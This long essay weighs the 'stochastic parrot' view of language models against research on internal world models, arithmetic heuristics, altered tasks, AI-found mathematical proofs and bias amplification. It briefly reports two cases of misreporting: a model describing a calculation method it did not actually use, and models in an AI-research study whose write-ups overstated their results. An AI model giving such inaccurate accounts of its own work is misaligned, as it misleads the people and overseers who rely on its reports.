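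Some of the trouble came from dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and giving each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were close together in space. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original network had learned only a rough map of space. They trained new networks on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding random noise to make the predictions more stable.

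What these networks represented depended on how many earlier positions they could use. In the network that could use 100, a linear probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. In the network that could use only two, it was the other way around. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian one made better long-range predictions.

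The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from Othello, because Liu and colleagues used only probes. To test whether the network uses its internal representation of the force, they would need to edit that representation and see whether the planet's predicted path changed. But if they are right, the network could predict the path without Newton's law when its input included enough of the orbit to fit an ellipse.

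Failing to discover gravity also doesn't show that a system has no model of the world. Kepler didn't know Newton's law, but he had a model of the solar system. A representation of a planet's orbit is a model of the situation, even without a law of gravity to explain why the planet moves as it does. The original network's failure is more serious than Kepler's, though, because its answers about force were inconsistent with each other.

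### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Language models can do arithmetic without memorising the answers or using the method that children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including two versions of Llama 3, do simple sums. They found that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each push the answer in roughly the right direction.

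The network can answer "226 − 68 =" by combining several rules, none of which gives the answer alone. One of its units is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other units respond to patterns such as whether the first number is even. If one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both. A third rule, perhaps for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, would pick out 158.

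Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to a rule of this sort. To test whether the rules mattered, they switched off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. Several rules contribute to each answer, so switching off one didn't reduce accuracy to zero.

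Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer example of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one route to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. It combined the two to get 95, so it calculated the answer rather than parroting it. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model more or less parroted the method people learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, instead of describing its own calculation.

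A model that uses rules of thumb can still be doing real calculation. If the rules are accurate and there are enough of them, they produce the right answer to sums that the model has never seen. But they aren't guaranteed to work for every pair of numbers, and in Llama 3 they didn't. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the models they studied store multi-digit numbers as single tokens, which makes the school method hard to use. A model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

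### Does a patchy world model count?

A network's representation of the world can be incomplete in a systematic way. Vafa and colleagues took networks that could already play Othello and trained them further to draw the board. The networks often drew discs in the wrong colour, but the legal moves on the incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. They had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. What they had learned from predicting moves was less useful when the researchers trained them on other questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs along the edge.

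The training data also affects how much a network represents. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues compared two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random ones. The version trained on random games nearly always recognised when two openings led to the same position, and it continued to play almost perfectly when the researchers changed its moves. The championship version usually failed to recognise such positions, and its play broke down as soon as the researchers changed a move. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games cover only a small part of what can happen on a board.

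General-purpose language models can have the same problem. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Its perfect score on the puzzles did not reveal this inconsistency. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

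Bender and her co-authors denied that a language model's text is grounded in *any* model of the world, so even a partial model with these failures is enough to refute their claim. People's mental maps are incomplete too. Many drivers who know the way to work would get lost after a road closure, but they still have some idea where things are.

The failures do support the weaker claim that a language model's success on familiar tasks doesn't show that it represents the situation correctly. Next-token training rewards a network for representing whatever helps with prediction, but doesn't reward a more accurate representation if a shortcut predicts equally well. The colours of the discs help to predict nearly every move in Othello, but most of the Manhattan map hardly helps to predict the shortest routes, and the network trained on those routes didn't learn it.

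A chatbot's world model will therefore be more complete for some subjects than for others. Texas and its capital appear in a lot of text and help to predict it, whereas the inside of a particular reader's house does not. Researchers have tested only a few subjects in commercial models, and most of their detailed results come from small networks trained on a single game or city. They have shown that the second claim in the parrot paper is false as a general statement about systems that predict text, but they can't yet say how much of the world any current chatbot represents.

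## Can models solve problems that are not in their training data?

The taxi network trained on shortest routes did well until it had to take a detour. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers ran similar tests on commercial chatbots by changing one thing in tasks the chatbots could already do. The chatbots often got the new version wrong, which helped persuade many people that "stochastic parrot" was a fair description.

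### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues altered 11 tasks so that the usual answer was wrong but the usual method still worked. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where "10" means nine. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9 it is 100, because 7 and 2 make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again. Another task was judging whether a chess opening would be legal if the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. GPT-4 and the other models tested usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did much worse than on the originals.

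People are also slower in base 9, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model had only memorised sums. But a person who understands carrying can get the right answer by working carefully, and GPT-4 often made mistakes even when it wrote out its steps.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, Tom McCoy and colleagues (2023) kept the task the same and varied how likely the answer was. They gave GPT-4 messages in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The cipher is decoded one letter at a time, so how likely the words are shouldn't matter. GPT-4 was also much better at shifts of 13 places, which people use online to hide spoilers, than at shifts of two. McCoy's group attributed these results to pretraining, which rewards a model for producing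 likely text, so it tends to do so even when the right answer is unlikely.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered most models' scores, though the best model's score hardly changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185, presumably because a number after "but" in a school problem is usually needed for the answer.

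*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025), Apple's best-known paper on this question, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Giving them a procedure for solving the Hanoi puzzle didn't help.

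Critics quickly found problems with the design. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes

$$2^n - 1$$

moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. The models had to list every move. Even at five tokens a move, 15 discs would take more than 160,000 tokens, and the researchers allowed 64,000. Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reported that models did well on 15 discs when they could answer with a short program that prints the moves. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the larger puzzles about crossing a river had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to do something impossible.

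These objections explain the collapse on the largest puzzles, but not why one model could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi yet failed a river puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few examples of river puzzles of that size. If so, the result fits the finding by McCoy's group that a model does better on what is common in its training text, even when the rarer material is no harder.

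Those scores are now out of date. When McCoy's group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 2024, it did much better than GPT-4, although its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with new problems every year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that only a few years ago people mocked the best models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. It would be surprising if small kiwis still troubled the leading models of late 2026. Models may well still prefer common answers, though less strongly, because pretraining still rewards likely text.

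### Following the rules of an invented language

A model that fails an altered task may still be able to do more than reuse patterns, so these failures can't settle the question. Solving a task can settle it if familiar patterns would lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used invented languages to design such tasks.

They were testing what they call the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which says that what a model does can ultimately be explained by "token co-occurrence statistics, surface-level syntactic patterns, and similar symbolic patterns". They describe it as a claim that people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply, and don't attribute it to Bender and her co-authors. They accept that everything a language model does might count as pattern matching if a pattern can be as abstract as you like,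 but the hypothesis is about superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to follow which.

Each prompt described a language in plain English and gave no examples of it. The researchers collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five models: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama (a base model) and two versions of Qwen, only one of which writes out its thinking. Most rules had three differently worded prompts, in case the phrasing affected the outputs.

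To check whether the tasks were in the models' training data, the researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, which appeared a few times in unrelated contexts.

The first group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". In one condition, the model simply wrote a story in English. In another, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for an English story. In the last, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models merely tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt, the last two conditions should have similar results. For three of the models, the researchers removed stray English from the outputs and then measured what share of all letter pairs were on the list. The median shares were:

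| Model | English story | English story, rare pairs in prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the pairs had a small effect, but the instruction to use them had a very large one. Qwen without thinking showed the same pattern. Llama barely used the pairs, and its results in the last two conditions were too similar to tell apart. The measure is crude because it counts letter pairs without checking whether the output tells a story or means anything.

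In the second group, the model had to follow each main verb with an irrelevant verb ending in "-qw". Neighbouring verbs in English are usually related, so this instruction goes against a strong pattern. A second version of the prompt added that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning and feel random. With this addition, all five models produced verb pairs that were less similar in meaning. But the models also marked fewer verbs correctly, perhaps because the extra requirement made the rest of the task harder.

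The third group was the hardest and had answer keys. One task was to translate between two invented systems under about 15 rules at once. In the first system, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copies the ending it reads will get the tense wrong every time. All five models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. This is a weak test, because output that reuses fragments of the prompt in the wrong order would probably pass it too.

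The other translation task removes that shortcut. Its answers are mostly numbers and punctuation, and share no characters with the prompt. For example, the prompt has the word "two" where the answer needs "2". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with thinking had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen with thinking also sometimes matched an answer key exactly. No model could get 15 or more interacting rules right by accident, so these few exact answers are better evidence against the strong hypothesis than the averages are.

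Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof that some models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction even when familiar patterns favor a different response. They explicitly don't conclude that models reason in general or understand as people do, and they haven't identified what kind of abstraction the models use. The study covers only some of the 14 rules they are testing, and a copying error left one story task with fewer prompt wordings than they intended.

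They also think the results refute the strong hypothesis for base models, but that claim goes further than the evidence. Llama, their only base model, changed its verbs as instructed, but it had the weakest results and failed the task with the best controls. Most of the successes came from models with further training, and the clearest came from a model that writes out its thinking. None of the five was a leading model by 2026, so the failures probably understate what current systems can do.

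### Problems that nobody had solved

If nobody has ever solved a mathematical problem, its solution can't be in the training data. Open problems are therefore a good test of whether models can only rehash their training data, although a problem considered open sometimes has a forgotten solution in an old journal.

That complication was common at first. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left thousands of questions, and AI tools helped move about 100 of them onto the solved list in the months after October 2025. Scientific American reported that most of this help was a kind of improved literature search. In many other cases a model combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician, and in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input. A sceptic could still have said that models were mainly good at looking things up.

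On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and described it as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People improved on the result within weeks.

OpenAI released the largest batch, 722 papers on 372 open problems, on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven.

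One of the 372 was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns problems such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the best division is extremely hard, but a standard method quickly finds one that is fairly close. The conjecture implies that, for this and many similar problems, guaranteeing even a slightly better approximation is as hard as finding the best answer.

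Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist, had worked toward a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes the messages she sent him after she looked at OpenAI's paper. Proofs in this area typically rely on a "code", a way of writing down a solution with enough redundancy that someone can check it by reading only a few symbols. Researchers had been using the "long code" and the "short code". Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by "some crazy recursive construction". She had expected a more natural code to work, and still thinks it might.

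She thought much less of the writing, which she could not follow without help from another AI model. The paper cites earlier work without explaining why it applies, and many of its citations are irrelevant. The prose alone might have led her to conclude that the model was a stochastic parrot.

A result from November is harder still to explain as repetition. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, takes about $n^3$ steps by the method taught at school. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and computer scientists have tried ever since to find the smallest possible exponent, called $\omega$. Many of them were confident that it was 2. OpenAI's models proved that

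$$\omega = \tfrac{9}{4}$$

Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in the other answer. The training text must have contained many statements of that opinion, and the model's answer contradicts them.

That same month, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. By early December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. About a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Counterexamples can be found by trying many possibilities, so the low share is evidence that the models aren't succeeding just by brute force.

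These results refute the popular reading of "stochastic parrot", that a language model can only rehash its training data.

### Inventing a method is harder than proving a theorem

Models seem less capable when they aren't given a precise statement to prove. Noam Brown of OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that the company's model wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", in a remark quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge. He added that the model had failed on other major problems. Models have since solved several of those problems, but this doesn't show that they can pose interesting conjectures.

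In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a new idea in AI research. They chose a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to invent something that improved performance as much. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

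Epoch AI also gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. This behavior is much closer to the popular idea of a "stochastic parrot" than anything in the Unique Games proof.

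The results differ partly because the researchers chose what to count in different ways. Out of about 4,000 problems, OpenAI published those on which its model made progress. Owen and Bye picked one target in advance, and a system that succeeds one time in eleven would usually fail such a test. The models also differed. Finally, training experiments are slow and noisy, whereas a mathematician or a program can check each step of a proof.

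But the contrast is probably also real. A conjecture gives a model an exact target, and most famous ones come with decades of partial results. Someone looking for a better training method has to decide which questions are worth asking, and the models did that badly. Owen and Bye describe their results as early, and one training technique is a small sample, so it is too soon to treat this weakness as a fixed limit.

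### Did the proof checker do the work?

A defender of the parrot description could credit other parts of the system for the new proofs. Many of them have been certified by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Perhaps the model generates large numbers of plausible but meaningless proofs, and Lean filters out all but the few that happen to be right.

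The numbers rule this out. Suppose a proof were only 1,000 tokens long, and the model faced just two plausible options for each token. The number of possible proofs would be

$$2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}$$

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a typical result in the October release took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Even 20 million tokens would only be enough to write out 20,000 of those proofs. A checker can verify a proof but can't find one, so the model has to make good choices at nearly every step to produce a proof that the checker will accept. Besides, only 42% of the 372 problems came with a complete Lean certificate.

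Proof checkers such as Lean make the results more trustworthy. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (the title is a joke about the phrase), Aaronson (2026) observes that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed. Models working without a checker still produce convincing proofs that are wrong.

The "stochastic parrots" claim is easier to defend if models solve new problems because of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely text. The 2021 paper's definition of a language model mentions only string prediction, so Bender could say she was right about the systems she described and that developers have since built something different.

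This is a reasonable defence of what she wrote in 2021, but it doesn't support the claim about current chatbots, which most people now use the phrase to describe. It may also understate what models learn in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that a model already makes occasionally, so some of the ability must have existed before that training began. Othello-GPT learned its game from next-token prediction alone.

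### Can recombining old ideas produce new ones?

Another defence accepts that the proofs are new but argues that they could still be recombinations of old parts. There is good evidence that many of them are. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned, and calls the solutions "deeply creative".

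Another of the October papers made partial progress toward proving the Riemann hypothesis. It showed that certain numbers that control the spread of the primes can't lie in a region from which mathematicians had never been able to exclude them. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined anyone could prove the result without proving the full hypothesis.

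So recombination can produce very important results, and people work this way too. Sauer opens with the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If combining known methods to solve a famous problem is parroting, then most mathematicians are parroting too, and the word no longer describes a weakness of language models.

The 2021 paper more specifically described a system that relies on how sequences combine in its training text. Sauer's trick had never appeared with most of the material around it in the new proofs. To use it there, a system has to determine whether the conditions for the trick hold in an unfamiliar setting, and adapt the rest of the argument if they don't. It can't do either by relying on how often the pieces occurred together in earlier papers.

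Moshkovitz's reaction suggests that some results are more than combinations of known parts, but she was describing her first look at a paper she found almost unreadable. Mathematicians may yet trace the strange code to something in the literature. Leech and colleagues assess the originality of each result separately, which seems wiser than judging all 372 together.

### Is it reasoning if the system doesn't understand?

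The last defence of the parrot metaphor is that solving a problem isn't the same as understanding it. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), Kempt and Lavie partly accept this but still want to drop the metaphor. They think it was apt for early language models but not for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, test them, correct mistakes and continue from the corrected text. Unlike a parrot, which learns nothing from hearing itself talk, a reasoning model can use its own output to reach a conclusion it couldn't have reached in one go.

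Kempt and Lavie cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) that transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, can solve more kinds of problems when they are allowed to write intermediate steps than when they must answer at once. A calculation with many stages may not fit into a single pass through the network, but the model can write down the result of each stage and read it back.

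Kempt and Lavie conclude that imitating the process of thinking aloud is a form of reasoning if it solves the problem. One objection is Searle's remark from 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But reasoning seems more like addition than like rain, at least if it means getting from premises to conclusions that follow from them. A simulated calculator that adds 36 and 59 gets a real 95, and a proof is valid however somebody found it.

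Kempt and Lavie also expect this kind of reasoning to stay brittle, because models lack common sense and a connection to the world. Two problems can look alike but have different underlying causes, and a model that follows the structure of the text may treat them the same way. The five small kiwis are a good example. However, Kempt and Lavie go too far when they rely on the common view that language models have no internal map of the world, since researchers have found such maps, complete or partial, inside several networks.

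Kempt and Lavie also argue for dropping the metaphor because people who think of a chatbot as a parrot may underestimate it, and so take fewer precautions or see less need for regulation. That would work against the purpose of Bender and her co-authors, who introduced the phrase as a warning. But this concern is not evidence about whether the description is true, and Kempt and Lavie offer no data on how the phrase affects people.

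Bender's own position is about meaning, and mathematics is a poor test of it. Lean checks a proof purely as a sequence of symbols, without access to what they mean, so writing a formal proof is a clear example of a task that a system can do by manipulating form. But if manipulating form is enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then we can predict very little about what a system will be unable to do from its lack of access to meaning.

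Mathematicians have their own version of the complaint. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." By that standard the Riemann proof is unfinished, because nobody has yet turned its 17.4 million lines of Lean code into ideas a person can follow. Aaronson expects that to take years. But Thurston was talking about understanding in people. Mathematicians' inability to explain the proof so far reflects their own understanding and how badly models write. It doesn't establish what the model that found the proof represented while it was working.

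## How can a model become more biased than its data?

A system that only repeated its training text would be exactly as biased as that text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" nevertheless predicted that language models would amplify the biases they pick up. If they do, something must make their output differ from the data. Researchers know of several possible causes, including a setting that developers can change quickly.

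### How do researchers measure amplification?

The standard measure comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied programs that look at a photo and report what someone is doing and whether that person is a man or a woman. They define the bias of an activity $o$ toward a group $g$ as

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of images that show the activity with a member of that group. If women are the cooks in 67 of 100 cooking images, the score of cooking toward women is 0.67. With two groups, a score above 0.5 counts as a bias.

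Amplification is the rise in this score from the training data to the program's predictions on new images, averaged over all activities:

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o\,:\,b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

Here $b^*$ is the score in the training data, $\tilde b$ is the score in the predictions, $|O|$ is the number of activities and $|G|$ is the number of groups. The condition under the second sum limits the sum to the group that the training data favours for each activity.

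In the best-known example, women were the cooks in 67% of the training images of cooking and 84% of the model's predictions. Cooking was an extreme case, as the average rise was 5 percentage points for activities and, in another collection of photos, 3.6 points for objects such as forks and keyboards. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The rise tended to be larger where the data was already lopsided, averaging 7.2 points for activities in which one gender's share was more than 70%.

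Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure. For example, men appear in about 71% of the photos in the second collection but in only 56% of those with an oven, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. The 2017 measure still counts ovens as biased toward men, because 56% is more than half. The program then reported men with ovens even less often than they appeared in the data. This strengthened the real stereotype, but the measure recorded it as a 10-point *reduction* in bias. Wang and Russakovsky's version counts a group and an object as linked only if they appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

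Another fault is that the measure mixes two kinds of error. Men appeared in 70% of the training photos with a keyboard and in 83% of the predictions. Either the sight of a man made the program more likely to report a keyboard, or the sight of a keyboard made it more likely to report a man. Wang and Russakovsky calculate the two separately:

$$\text{gender} \to \text{object:}\quad P(\hat T \mid A) - P(T \mid A)$$

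$$\text{object} \to \text{gender:}\quad P(\hat A \mid T) - P(A \mid T)$$

$A$ is the person's gender, $T$ is the presence of the object, and a hat marks the program's prediction. When a photo actually contained a keyboard, the program reported a man 78% of the time, 8 points above the true share of men in those photos. When a photo contained a man, the program reported keyboards less often than it should have. The fault was therefore in how the program recognised gender, and a better keyboard detector wouldn't have fixed it.

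The same distinction applies to text. A model might write "she" too often after "The nurse said that", make too many of its female characters nurses, or do both.

Wang and Russakovsky also showed that a small change can remove nearly all of the measured amplification. The program reported a man in 75.6% of the photos, when only 71.2% contained one. They adjusted the cut-off for reporting a man until the two percentages matched, and average amplification fell from 4 points to 0.1. The method Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification lowered it only to 2.1. These figures use the flawed 2017 measure, so some stereotypes may still have been amplified. But the network itself did not change, so most of the measured amplification came from the way the program turned the network's scores into answers.

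### What happens when a program picks the likeliest word?

Language models also need a rule for turning probabilities into an answer. Suppose that 70% of the training sentences about some job use "he" and 30% use "she", and that nothing else in the sentence hints at the person's gender. If the model gives "he" a probability of $p$, its average penalty in pretraining is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

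The loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. It is 0.67 at $p = 0.84$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Pretraining therefore discourages exaggeration. A base model that has learned the ratio will write "he" 70% of the time when sampled at temperature 1, so a perfect stochastic parrot wouldn't amplify bias in this example.

Lowering the temperature changes that, as it did with the hospital table. Dividing the model's scores by $\tau$ has the effect of raising the odds to the power $1/\tau$:

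$$\frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and the share of "he" rises to 84%. The size of the effect depends on the starting point:

| "He" in the training text | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | a tie |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
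| 70% | 60% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

A temperature above 1 weakens the bias, but it also lets in more odd words.

Nucleus sampling, another common setting, can have a similar effect. The program chooses only from the most likely words, keeping just enough of them to reach a total probability of, say, 90%. If "he" has a probability of 92% and "she" 8%, the program drops "she", whereas it would keep both pronouns if the split were 70/30.

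Always picking the most likely option can make a model more accurate. If a program has to guess the gender of 100 people in a job that is 70% male, with no other information, it will be right about 70 times by always guessing "man". If it guesses "man" at random 70% of the time, it will be right only about 58 times, because $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) includes a similar example with photos of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, that give no clue to which is which. The most accurate program labels all of them nurses. In such cases, a developer has to choose between accuracy and the right proportions. But a story about an imaginary engineer has no correct pronoun, so always writing "he" doesn't make the model more accurate.

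All of this depends on the model being unsure. If the text has already introduced the engineer as Maria, the probability of "she" is close to 1 at any normal temperature. Wang and Russakovsky's experiments with photos fit this explanation. When they trained models on photos with the people covered up, amplification from object to gender rose from 2.7 points to 4.9, because the models could see less of the person and relied more on the objects.

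### What does preference training do to the odds?

Preference training can have the same effect as a low temperature, but it changes the model itself. Developers usually don't train for reward alone. They add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, so the goal becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

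where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the new one. KL is a standard measure of how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance counts. The best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

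Take the 70/30 job again, and suppose that the answer with "he" earns 0.1 more reward because it sounds slightly more natural. In the usual mathematical model of judges' choices, a gap of 0.1 means that they pick that answer 52.5% of the time. Hardly anyone would notice such a slight preference, but its effect depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds of "he" grow | Share of "he" after training |
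|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 95% |

Preference training has no built-in tendency to strengthen stereotypes, because the same formula applies when the judges slightly prefer "she". With the same gap of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the share of "he" then falls from 70% to 46%.

There is good evidence that judges prefer typical text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct from a public dataset. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave it. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An answer clearly more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred than one clearly less typical. In four other datasets, one of them with GPT-4 as the judge, the more typical answer was preferred in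 about 52% to 62% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then split the reward into two parts, the real quality of the answer and a bonus for being typical, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Putting this into the solution above gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both and cancels out. This leaves the old probability raised to a power greater than 1, which is also the effect of a low temperature. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2, and 70% becomes 84%, as it does at a temperature of 0.5.

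Zhang's group estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.6. That number can't be used directly in the formula, because they calculated it from the average log-probability per token rather than the log-probability of the whole answer. The raters may also have had good reasons for liking typical answers, such as clarity, that a correctness score would not measure. Although the evidence concerns typical text in general, it is reasonable to infer that the same preference strengthens social stereotypes, since many stereotypes are typical. But some raters will dislike a stereotype more than they like familiar wording.

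Preference training also can't explain all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the poems from one family of models, Tulu 3, were at each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%. The score dropped to 20.8% after instruction tuning and to 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the drop came before preference training. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some model families lose the most variety in instruction tuning and others in preference training, and some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match.

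Some narrowing may come from accurately copying narrow training data rather than amplifying its biases. Given the opening words "Without a goodbye", one model in Zhang's study wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno studied a similar habit in another model, which kept writing about lighthouses and someone called Elias, and traced it to 3,053 stories in the data its developers had used after pretraining. Elias appears far more often in that model's writing than on the web, but perhaps no more often than in those stories.

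Researchers call the extreme form of this narrowing "mode collapse", where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose between options with equal probability, they picked the same option more than 94% of the time. In some cases the favoured option's score was over 14 points too high relative to the others, making it more than a million times as likely. Raising the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

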